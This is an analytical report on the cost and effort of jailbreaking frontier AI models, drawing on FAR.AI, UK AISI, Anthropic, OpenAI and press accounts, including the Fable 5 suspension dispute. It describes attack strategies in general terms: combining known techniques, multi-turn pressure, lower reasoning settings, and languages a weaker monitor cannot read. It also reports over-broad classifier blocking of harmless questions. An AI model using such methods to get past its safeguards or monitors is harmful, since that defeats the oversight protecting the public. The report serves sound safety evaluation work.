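cost = *c* × (8 + 95*s*) × (1/*u*) × *d*

The last term, *d*, corrects for near-duplicates. Suppose for now that *d* is 1, a request to the cooking assistant costs five cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, and 2% pass both tests. The attacker then sends an average of 17.5 requests per candidate, which costs about 88 cents, and needs an average of 50 candidates to find a jailbreak, so each jailbreak costs about $44.

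The correction *d* rises above 1 when the successful candidates share many building blocks. Timm and colleagues argue that a model is less exposed by ten variations on one idea than by ten separate ideas. That is a good reason to count weaknesses differently, but the similarity does not change how many attempts this attacker needs on average. If one candidate in 50 works and he picks them at random, he needs about 50. The corrected estimate therefore partly reflects the attacker's effort and partly how varied the model's weaknesses are.

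This method puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither range includes biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model. Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini by both methods, but its weakest domain depends on the method. Cyber is the cheapest by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four by the detailed estimate.

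### Testing the $14,200 figure

For a model with no finds, *u* would be zero and the formula would give an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues use the rule of three. If 1,000 candidates produce no find, an attacker needs at least about 333 candidates per find on average.

The cost of testing those candidates should depend heavily on whether the attacker uses the screen. If nearly every candidate fails the screen, an attacker who uses it sends about eight requests per candidate. An attacker who skips it sends 103 and pays about 13 times as much. Yet Timm and colleagues give the same bound of $14,200 for both attackers. The formula gives equal bounds only if nearly every candidate passes the screen, which is implausible for models on which no candidate proved universal. If $14,200 is correct without the screen, the bound with it should be about $1,100.

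The bound is also identical for every model and domain in which the search found no jailbreak, including Grok and Gemini in biology, although the formula is supposed to use each model's own fees. Timm and colleagues call it a "statistical ceiling", and it looks more like a shared cap than a separate estimate for Fable 5 or Sol. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* puts the gap between the least and most robust models at more than a hundredfold, but that figure compares this cap with Grok's simple average of $58.

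The counts of successful combinations provide a comparison that does not depend on fees:

- In the random search, 6.3% of combinations were universal on Grok and 1.8% on Gemini. Finding none in 1,000 gives an upper limit of about 0.3% for Fable 5 and Sol. Such combinations are therefore at least 21 times as common on Grok, and at least six times as common on Gemini, if we treat the two measured rates as exact.
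- Among the expert's combinations, 77% were universal on Grok and 46% on Gemini. Finding none in 500 gives an upper limit of about 0.6%, so the ratios are at least about 130 and 77.

The expert's results support a hundredfold difference between Grok and the two strongest models in success rate, but not in dollar cost. The results also reflect one person's choices, and another expert might have chosen differently. The expert's combinations shared many building blocks, so a safeguard that defeated a few of these could have stopped hundreds of attacks at once.

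Many working attacks could exist despite the random search's result. If 0.3% of 100 million combinations were universal, there would be 300,000 of them. FAR.AI's result shows that universal attacks are rare among combinations of these 67 building blocks, but doesn't rule them out.

### Older and newer versions

FAR.AI also tested an earlier version, Grok 4.3. In biology, the expert-guided combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. If the two versions were equally vulnerable and the jailbreaks were independent, the chance that all ten would be on the older version would be about 0.1%. The evidence is weaker than that because similar combinations tend to succeed or fail together, but Grok probably became harder to jailbreak in biology.

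In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as its predecessor, and it had more overall in the random search. An average across domains would have hidden this difference. When FAR.AI sent requests without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 blocked over 80% of the biological requests before the model could reply, but none of the cyber or explosives requests. Gemini had a similar imbalance.

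FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on Fable 5 or Sol, but it also found none on the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The test was therefore too easy for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to show whether the newer versions are harder to break. Measuring improvement at this level would require attacks that at least sometimes succeed against the older version.

FAR.AI planned to add models as developers released them, but its July results predate GPT-6 Astra and later versions of Grok. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* rank Grok 4.7 third, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. F5 sells security products and uses a different test, so its ranking does not show that xAI fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found.

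Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has results for models as recent as November 2026, reports that a single attempt to get harmful help with biological weapons succeeds 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 34 on average to succeed once against Astra, and would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 100. At five minutes per attempt, 34 attempts would take a person nearly three hours. At 50 cents per attempt, a program could make them for $17. But each success is a single break, and an attacker might need many more attempts to find a reusable one.

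### What expert guidance adds

Guidance from one expert raised the share of combinations that were universal jailbreaks about 12-fold on Grok 4.5 and 26-fold on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Grok, an attacker would need to try an average of about 16 random combinations to find a universal jailbreak, but only 1.3 of the expert's. On Gemini, the average falls from about 56 to 2.2. The expert's combinations were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

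The expert did not tailor the combinations to any particular model. The expert and random search tended to succeed most in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two weaker models. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made better use of the same weaknesses instead of finding different ones. This suggests that a developer can use random search to find where its safeguards are weak, but that the search's success rate will greatly underestimate how often a skilled attacker gets past them.

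FAR.AI's prices do not include the expert's time. If an expert paid $100 an hour took ten minutes to specify each combination, finding one that works on Gemini would cost about $36 in labour, plus usage fees, compared with $278 in fees for the random search. If nothing in the collection worked on a model, the expert's time would be wasted too.

### Attacks that respond to the model

FAR.AI fixed each attack in advance and left out programs that repeatedly revise an attack based on the model's responses. Timm and colleagues say such programs can be especially effective against the most robust models, but cost too much to run for thousands of combinations. The published prices therefore don't show how cheaply one of these programs could break Fable 5 or Sol.

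Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco, a networking and security company, compared single prompts with longer conversations on 15 models. Longer conversations raised the success rate from about 18% to 73% on Gemini 3 Pro, from a few per cent to nearly 25% on GPT-5.4, and from a few per cent to between 11% and 16% on Claude models.

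The models also ranked differently in conversations than on single prompts. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate in conversations, about 8%. A developer that chose a model for its resistance to single prompts could therefore get one that fails more often than others when the attacker persists. These success rates do not show how many of the attacks were universal.

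A model's reasoning setting can also change the cost of an attack. Cisco's attacks succeeded 88% of the time against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, and about half as often with it on. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning levels, so an attacker who can choose a lower level might pay less than the published prices.

### OpenAI's 700,000 GPU-hours

OpenAI says it spent over 700,000 "A100e" GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The unit converts time on different chips into the equivalent time on an Nvidia A100. A thousand A100s would take about 29 days to do this. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 per GPU-hour, the search would cost a little over $1 million.

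An attacker could spend less than $1 million, because they can stop at the first weakness, whereas OpenAI wants to find as many as it can. The same total spending would average about $10,500 per jailbreak if the search found 100, and the easiest of those might have cost a few dollars. If the search found only one, that jailbreak would have cost the full $1 million.

The cost of the next jailbreak matters more, because OpenAI fixes the ones it finds. If the last 100,000 GPU-hours produced no new jailbreak, then by the rule of three the same program would need at least about 33,000 more on average to find one, or $50,000 at the assumed price. A developer could publish this figure without revealing any attacks. But it would apply only to that program, and an expert with a new idea might need far less, as UK AISI's repeated discovery of jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol suggests.

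More spending on defence can still raise an attacker's costs. If OpenAI has already run every cheap search an outsider would try, and fixed what it found, the outsider has to pay for a longer search or a better method. OpenAI plans to keep running automated attacks while people use the models, which should also catch some weaknesses that appear when it changes the safeguards.

OpenAI has also trained a model called GPT-Red to find attacks. It improves by practising over many rounds, and OpenAI says it is currently strongest at prompt injection. OpenAI measures GPT-Red's success per query to the target model. This measure excludes the cost of training GPT-Red, which would matter to an attacker who had to build a similar model.

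### Comparing expert hours with machine costs

GPT-5.5 is one of the few models that both UK AISI's experts and FAR.AI's program attacked. The experts found a jailbreak for its cyber safeguards in six hours, which would cost about $600 at $100 an hour if those are person-hours. FAR.AI's program tried 1,500 combinations and found no jailbreak in cyber or any other domain. OpenAI had updated the safeguards in between, so FAR.AI probably attacked a stronger version, which makes these results weak evidence that a person was cheaper than a program.

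Human testing and automated search agree better about biology. Davies reports that UK AISI's testers needed five hours (about $500 of labour) to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes (about $17) for other harmful content. FAR.AI's program also did worst in biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found jailbreaks in every other domain. Developers seem to have made jailbreaks for biological misuse harder to find for both people and programs.

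In February 2026, UK AISI reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

For a weakly defended model, hiring an expert may not be worth the money. The $58 average for Grok 4.5 would buy about 35 minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour. Automated search becomes more expensive if the attacker has to write the software first or keeps losing accounts. A test that recorded labour, fees and lost accounts for the same jailbreak would show which of them limits an attacker.

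## Whether every tested system has been broken

In a December 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that it had found universal jailbreaks for "every single system we've tested to date". By then it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, but that number includes tests of scientific and hacking ability, so it may have tested the safeguards of fewer systems. The report focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025.

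### What the claim covers

The same report's summary makes a weaker claim, that the institute found "vulnerabilities in every system we've tested". That would be true even if all the jailbreaks it found were narrow.

Even the stronger version doesn't specify the misuse domain in which the testers succeeded. If the cooking company forbids help with both pickling and baking, a tester who finds a technique that works on any pickling question has a universal jailbreak, even if nobody can get a cake recipe. Similarly, a system with strong biological safeguards could count as broken because the testers succeeded in another domain, which they often found much easier.

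The claim also depends on when testers stop. A team that attacks each system until it finds a jailbreak will have a perfect record, whether a system takes ten minutes or ten weeks. The team would fail only if it gave up or ran out of time.

Breaking every system tested so far is also limited evidence about the next one. If the institute had attacked 30 systems and broken them all, it could be 95% confident that at least about 90% of similar systems are breakable. With ten systems, that lower bound would be about 74%. But developers are trying to make new systems harder to break, so the next system may not be similar.

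UK AISI reported further attacks in 2026: an automated attack on the best-defended systems in February, a jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in spring, and several jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards before that model launched in summer. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra includes no UK AISI jailbreak test, so the public record does not cover that model.

Others have restated the finding more loosely. A summary of Davies's talk gives a "100% success rate across all systems". This is the share of systems broken, not the share of forbidden requests answered, which was 89% for one of the institute's own attacks. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that many security experts think all current models are susceptible to some form of jailbreaking. This claim includes models that UK AISI never tested, but it would be true even if each model had only a narrow jailbreak.

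### The search for a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is the hardest case for the claim that testers can break every system. A universal jailbreak of its cyber safeguards would also be unusually valuable, because the classifiers are meant to keep ordinary users from using the model's full ability to write exploits. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 with its safeguards off produced a full working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 88.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that answers when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, did so in 8.8%.

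Fable 5's safeguards follow the two-stage design of Anthropic's earlier classifiers, with an activation classifier doing the first screening. Anthropic trained them on examples of misuse and on attacks from its own automated red-teamers, with an emphasis on long agent tasks. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a hacking benchmark, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. Nobody was trying to disguise the hacking, so the test did not measure how well the safeguards resist a jailbreak.

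Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement, describes several tests by outsiders. One partner sent single harmful requests, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. This makes it unlikely that an attacker could break the cyber safeguards in ten minutes with a well-known method. The same announcement contains the first of several statements about universal jailbreaks:

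| Date in 2026 | Source | Statement or result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic | None in over 1,000 hours of an outside bounty; none by outside firms on long agent tasks; UK AISI "has made progress towards one" |
| 12 June | Anthropic | None by any tester, after thousands of hours in total |
| 30 June | Anthropic | None discovered "at the time of writing" |
| July | FAR.AI | None among 1,500 combinations of known techniques |
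| 1 September | Anthropic | No evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for the successor, Fable 5.1 |

The September statement does not extend the earlier ones, because it concerns a different model and because a universal jailbreak that is hard to find and use might not count as critical.

The June statements are also limited in scope. At launch, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. An attack that works on 89% of requests might not meet that definition, although UK AISI counted one as universal. The launch results also concern cybersecurity, so a jailbreak of Fable 5's biological safeguards would not contradict them.

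"Thousands of hours" is the combined total for the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams, and Anthropic does not say how many hours each spent. UK AISI may have spent few of them, since it had only a "brief initial testing window". If that window was 20 hours, the rule of three would put the institute's average time to a universal jailbreak at seven hours or more. Fable 5 could then be about as hard to break as GPT-5.5, which took the institute six hours. Thousands of hours of work by less successful testers would do little to rule this out.

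If UK AISI counts that window as a completed test, it had tested a system without finding a universal jailbreak, and its claim to have found one in "every system" it tested was no longer true by 12 June 2026. The claim still stood if the test was unfinished. Anthropic's launch announcement doesn't make clear whether the test was completed.

Anthropic reports that CAISI considers the safeguards extraordinarily strong, but it does not say whether the agency looked for a universal jailbreak. Testers could also reach that opinion after breaking the safeguards, if doing so had taken long enough.

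Franco (2026), who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, concludes that even the best-tested models are "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure", which appears to contradict Anthropic's conclusion. His software made hundreds of thousands of attempts to get Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 to answer 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three AI models checked the apparent successes.

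This does not require a universal jailbreak. If the software made 200,000 attempts and divided them evenly, each model faced about 13 attempts per request. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 13 attempts would get an answer to about 75% of the requests, even without a reliable technique. Franco's requests also covered ten categories of harm, whereas Fable 5's new classifiers guard only a few areas.

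### From launch to suspension and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it shortly afterwards. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

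VPN Central points out that talking a model out of a refusal is different from defeating a separate classifier. Anyone checking a claimed bypass of Fable 5 also has to establish which model wrote the answer, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifiers block.

Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, testing Fable 5 found a way to get information that someone could use in a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

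Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and said only that the threat was to national security. In a letter shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both offline.

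The government believed the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same national security threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. Another person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

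Anthropic replied that the bypass had produced nothing special. In its later tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same software flaws. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She thought the model had given the kind of help defenders need.

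These tests are good evidence that what Amazon's researchers obtained was already available elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what else the same technique could have obtained. To find that out, Anthropic would have to try the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-level model can do. Its redeployment announcement says the technique exposed no unique capabilities, but doesn't describe such a test. The government had not publicly argued that the technique would work on harder tasks, and according to Anthropic, even the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

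Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks reached an impasse on Tuesday, 16 June. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Anthropic had already said that such safeguards were probably impossible for any developer to build.

Anthropic eventually added a classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Someone who kept repeating the technique might still get through about once in 100 attempts, though Anthropic says the resulting answers would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only this known technique and does not measure how long it would take to find another.

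On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How the severity framework grades a jailbreak

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no common standard for deciding how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic has since published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

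- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
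- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, scores 0.

If the capability gain is 0, the assessors stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, they add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower.

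Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. Suppose someone uses a jailbreak to make a present-day model find Log4Shell when it would otherwise refuse to look for such flaws. The assessors first score how much capability the attacker has gained. Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is 0. They stop scoring there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy to use or well known it is.

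If the same jailbreak had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been above 0, even though the model's behaviour was the same. The assessors would then have scored the other three criteria and reached a higher level.

If Anthropic's tests are right, widely available models could match everything Fable 5 produced, so Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0. If the government was right that the technique unlocked something more dangerous, the capability gain would be above 0 and the other criteria would matter. Much of the June dispute was about the capability gain score. Anthropic has an interest in a rule that supports its side, but the rule is sensible because a jailbreak does little harm if it unlocks only what attackers can easily get elsewhere.

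Comparing each model with all the others carries a risk. If three companies' models gave the same dangerous help, each company could cite the other two and score its own jailbreak at 0. Attackers would still have the help, but no company would have a high-severity jailbreak to fix.

The time experts need to find a jailbreak affects only its discoverability score. A technique that took seven hours to develop scores low if its finder keeps it confidential, but receives the maximum the same day if the finder posts it online.

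### Bypasses in minutes and searches of thousands of hours

In a press release titled *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026), the South Korean AI security company AIM Intelligence says its researchers got Opus 4.6 to give detailed instructions for making biological and chemical weapons, and had earlier broken the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3 Pro in under five minutes. If the instructions were accurate, this was a serious failure, particularly as Anthropic says it runs classifiers against such requests on all its recent frontier models.

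The press release omits details needed to judge the claim, including how many requests the researchers tried, how many succeeded and who checked the answers. It says the bypass took "just 30 minutes following its release", which could mean half an hour of work or half an hour after the launch. AIM Intelligence sells automated red-teaming and safeguards, so it benefits commercially when other companies' models look insecure.

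The CJS scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, but this claim also lacks information needed to apply its criteria. The company does not compare the model's instructions with what an attacker could find elsewhere, so the capability gain is unknown. It calls the technique "near-universal" and says it worked on several sensitive topics, but gives no count to show how broadly it works. The short time it took suggests that specialists could discover the technique easily, but it is unclear how easily a novice could use it.

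Testers can bypass a system in 30 minutes and still fail to find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours. Suppose they get a cooking assistant to answer one forbidden baking question every half hour, each time with a wording that works on no other question. After 3,000 hours they would have 6,000 narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. A company that sells safeguards could announce that the assistant was jailbroken in 30 minutes, and the cooking company could announce that it withstood 3,000 hours of testing. Customers would need to know that the first company counted any jailbreak and the second counted only universal ones.

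Outsiders can also check a claimed jailbreak more easily than a report of failed searches. AIM Intelligence could let an independent expert run its attack and grade the answers. Thousands of hours of searching are harder to repeat, so readers depend more on the developer's description of who searched, for how long and for what.

### Not found, not findable at this cost and not there

FAR.AI's automated search found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, although UK AISI's experts had repeatedly found such jailbreaks. FAR.AI may have attacked a stronger version, but UK AISI expected that more red-teaming would still succeed. If FAR.AI's search can miss the kind of jailbreak UK AISI finds, its failure to find one for Fable 5 doesn't show that none exists.

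A system with no known universal jailbreak could still be broken at any time. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports "no universal jailbreak yet discovered" for an earlier system. In 2025, participants in Anthropic's public demonstration found a universal jailbreak of an older system in about a week, after a private bounty on a similar system had produced none. Anthropic expects that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 eventually.

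How much an unsuccessful search should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was to find a jailbreak if one existed. Suppose that, because of UK AISI's record, someone is 95% sure that a new system has a universal jailbreak. If a search would miss an existing jailbreak 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability only to about 94%:

0.95 × 0.8 / (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05) ≈ 0.94

If the search would miss an existing jailbreak only 5% of the time, the probability that one exists falls to about 49%. An unsuccessful search is therefore much stronger evidence when the testers have broken similar systems before.

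Failure to find a jailbreak is evidence only about the kind of attackers who tried and the amount of effort they made. Fable 5's bounty produced no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, which implies, at 95% confidence, that people like its participants would need at least about 333 hours on average to find one. Ten people working eight hours a day would reach that total in just over four days. This would be expensive for a hobbyist, but a government could easily afford it, and attackers with better skills or tools might need much less time.

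"Not there" means that no input would work. Testing cannot establish this for a useful model, because there are too many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens each. A program that tried a billion prompts a second for a century would try about 3 × 10¹⁸. Testers can focus on the most promising prompts, but they cannot know that they have thought of every promising idea.

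A developer could prevent all jailbreaks by making the system refuse everything, but then it would be useless. The wide safety margin around Fable 5's forbidden cyber requests is a small step toward refusing everything.

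## Why effort rose for some systems and not others

The UK AI Security Institute needed ten minutes to jailbreak one system's biological safeguards and over seven hours for a system released six months later. The later model may have been more capable, and so better at recognising what an attacker wanted, or its developer may have spent more on defending it. If capability is the main cause, jailbreaks will get harder as models improve, but if investment is, people could still break a very capable model in minutes when its developer has spent little on defence.

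Davies credits companies' targeted investment for models' improved resistance to jailbreaks. He recalls that when he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to stop giving harmful answers, but he says his team has not yet seen evidence that this is the main cause of the improvement.

### Capability scores and contest results

For its statistical evidence, the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with how often a selection of attacks from the Gray Swan contest succeeded against them. It reports an R² of 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31), so differences in GPQA score account for about 10% of the variation in robustness. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but knowing a model's score would narrow the likely range of its robustness by only about 5%.

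If the comparison covers all 19 models that the contest's organisers tested, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.17 to 0.67, so capability could account for anywhere from none to nearly half of the variation.

A model's capability is only loosely connected to its robustness. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had comparable capabilities but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not proportionately more robust. Models from the same developer also tended to fail against the same attacks, which suggests that how a developer trains its models affects their robustness.

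The contest data has three other limitations as evidence of how long jailbreaks take. First, it averages over many attacks, whereas an expert needs only one that works. Suppose attackers try 100 techniques for getting baking recipes out of two cooking assistants. On the first assistant, each technique works for a fifth of the questions. On the second, one technique always works and the other 99 never do. The second assistant's average success rate is 1%, compared with 20% for the first, but only the second has a universal jailbreak.

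The contest also tested agents on tasks such as protecting patients' records, often against indirect prompt injections. A system may resist these attacks better or worse than it resists a user who asks for help with a weapon.

Finally, classifiers built to block help with biological or chemical weapons would not have covered most of these tasks. The data mainly compares models without the strongest safeguards, so it is a reasonable test of the effect of capability alone. It doesn't measure spending, so it cannot show that investment explains the other 90% of the variation. Even the slight advantage of more capable models could come from investment, if the companies that build them also spend more on defence.

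*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a stronger relationship with size. Across seven models, the rank correlation between parameter count and attack success was −0.64, meaning larger models tended to be harder to jailbreak. But with so few models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

More recently, GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.5 at hacking without clearly becoming more resistant to jailbreaks. It completed UK AISI's 32-step network attack much more often than GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two of ten attempts. But when OpenAI switched off the other safeguards and ran long, adaptive jailbreak conversations, the two models resisted about equally well.

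Capability can even help attackers. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of an attacker who talks to a model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot understand. If the cooking company upgrades its assistant to speak Welsh but keeps a classifier that reads only English, the upgrade makes the assistant easier to jailbreak.

More capable models also lose less of their ability when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). On average, performance fell by 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. A jailbreak that makes a weaker model's answers too inaccurate to meet a tester's threshold may therefore succeed on a stronger model, which would shorten the search for one that works.

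### Differences between domains, providers and access

The most direct evidence against the capability explanation comes from a single model, which Davies's team jailbroke in about five hours for biological misuse and in ten minutes for other harmful requests. The model was equally capable in both tests, and Davies attributes the 30-fold difference to companies' investment in defending against a narrow set of biological requests.

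Part of the difference may come from the domain. The UK AI Security Institute notes that domains with fewer benign uses are easier for developers to defend, so the same defensive effort may protect better against biological misuse than against cyber misuse.

Effort also differs between providers, as in Davies's times of 30 minutes and five hours for two companies' recent models. The UK AI Security Institute says such gaps usually reflect how much a company has put into building and testing its defences, and which models it protects with the best ones. A company may have strong classifiers but leave them off a cheaper model. The institute's testers know a lot about these defences from working with the companies, but the institute publishes no spending figures that would let outsiders check its explanation.

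If each of these times comes from a single search, luck could explain much of either difference. The evidence for the general pattern is stronger than the evidence for the ratios, because FAR.AI's automated search was also least successful in biology on the models it could break.

The third contrast is between models that users can download and models that only the developer hosts. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model is as capable as a copy the developer hosts, but users can remove most of the developer's safeguards from it. The developer also cannot fix weaknesses in copies that people already have.

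The UK AI Security Institute reports that open-weight models took much less time to jailbreak than well-defended closed models. They took about as long as closed models from less careful providers, or closed models given requests that providers defend less well. Keeping a model closed therefore allows strong safeguards but does not guarantee them. The institute warns that letting customers fine-tune a hosted model can also create weaknesses.

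Removing some harmful material from the training data is a defence that could still work after someone downloads the model. The institute describes early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning certain dangerous skills while preserving its useful ones, which would leave an attacker less to unlock. It is still unclear how precisely this works in practice.

### What developers buy

Investment can pay for separate classifiers, wider margins around forbidden topics and faster repairs. In an internal test, OpenAI used the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found and measured how many tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks in OpenAI's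 first tests and on none after further repairs.

The 0% applies only to that attack, and UK AISI's experts still found others.

Quick repair matters most for attacks that are already public, like the one that broke the earlier of UK AISI's two biology systems. Anthropic says it is creating a team to monitor the main channels for reported jailbreaks around the clock. It promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

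A wider safety margin, meaning a lower threshold for blocking questions, can raise attack effort without any new technology. Suppose the cooking assistant's classifier scores each question from 0 to 100 for how much it resembles baking. If the company blocks scores above 70, it stops 2% of ordinary cooking questions and 80% of disguised baking questions, so an attacker trying different disguises needs five attempts on average. Lowering the threshold to 40 blocks 95% of disguised questions and raises the average to 20 attempts, but it also blocks 10% of ordinary ones.

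In the month before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams. It also made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited:** work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as building ransomware. The classifiers should block all of it.
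- **High-risk dual use:** work that security professionals do but criminals also need, such as penetration testing. Anthropic expects to block it until it can better limit access to people it trusts.
- **Low-risk dual use:** work that is more often defensive, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as part of the margin.
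- **Benign:** everyday work such as debugging and installing security updates. The classifiers are not supposed to block it, but sometimes do.

OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. Much of the increase probably reflects broader blocking rather than a tenfold rise in attackers caught. The earlier safeguards probably caught well over a tenth of clearly harmful activity, so even perfect safeguards facing the same users would catch less than ten times as much. If the earlier ones caught half, for example, perfect safeguards could only double that, and the rest of a tenfold increase would have to come from ambiguous or harmless requests.

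Ten times as much blocking does not mean ten times as much work for an expert. The time UK AISI took to jailbreak the models did not clearly rise between GPT-5.5 and Sol, perhaps partly because skilled attackers could avoid most of what was newly blocked.

### What ordinary users pay

Honest users immediately notice when filters have a wide margin. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that shortly after launch, the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 hand over to a weaker model. According to the article, Fable 5's filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped the company could adjust them over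 time.

Anthropic acknowledges that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. On 7 August 2026 it announced a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related handovers to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Professional work in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for much drug development.

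These effects on benign users create commercial pressure to relax the margin. A customer who pays for Fable 5 but keeps getting answers from a weaker model has a reason to try a competitor. Developers also want their best models to be useful, and Anthropic considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. When Sol blocks a request, OpenAI lets the user retry it on a less capable model. OpenAI says it will keep reducing the effect on benign users while maintaining strong protection.

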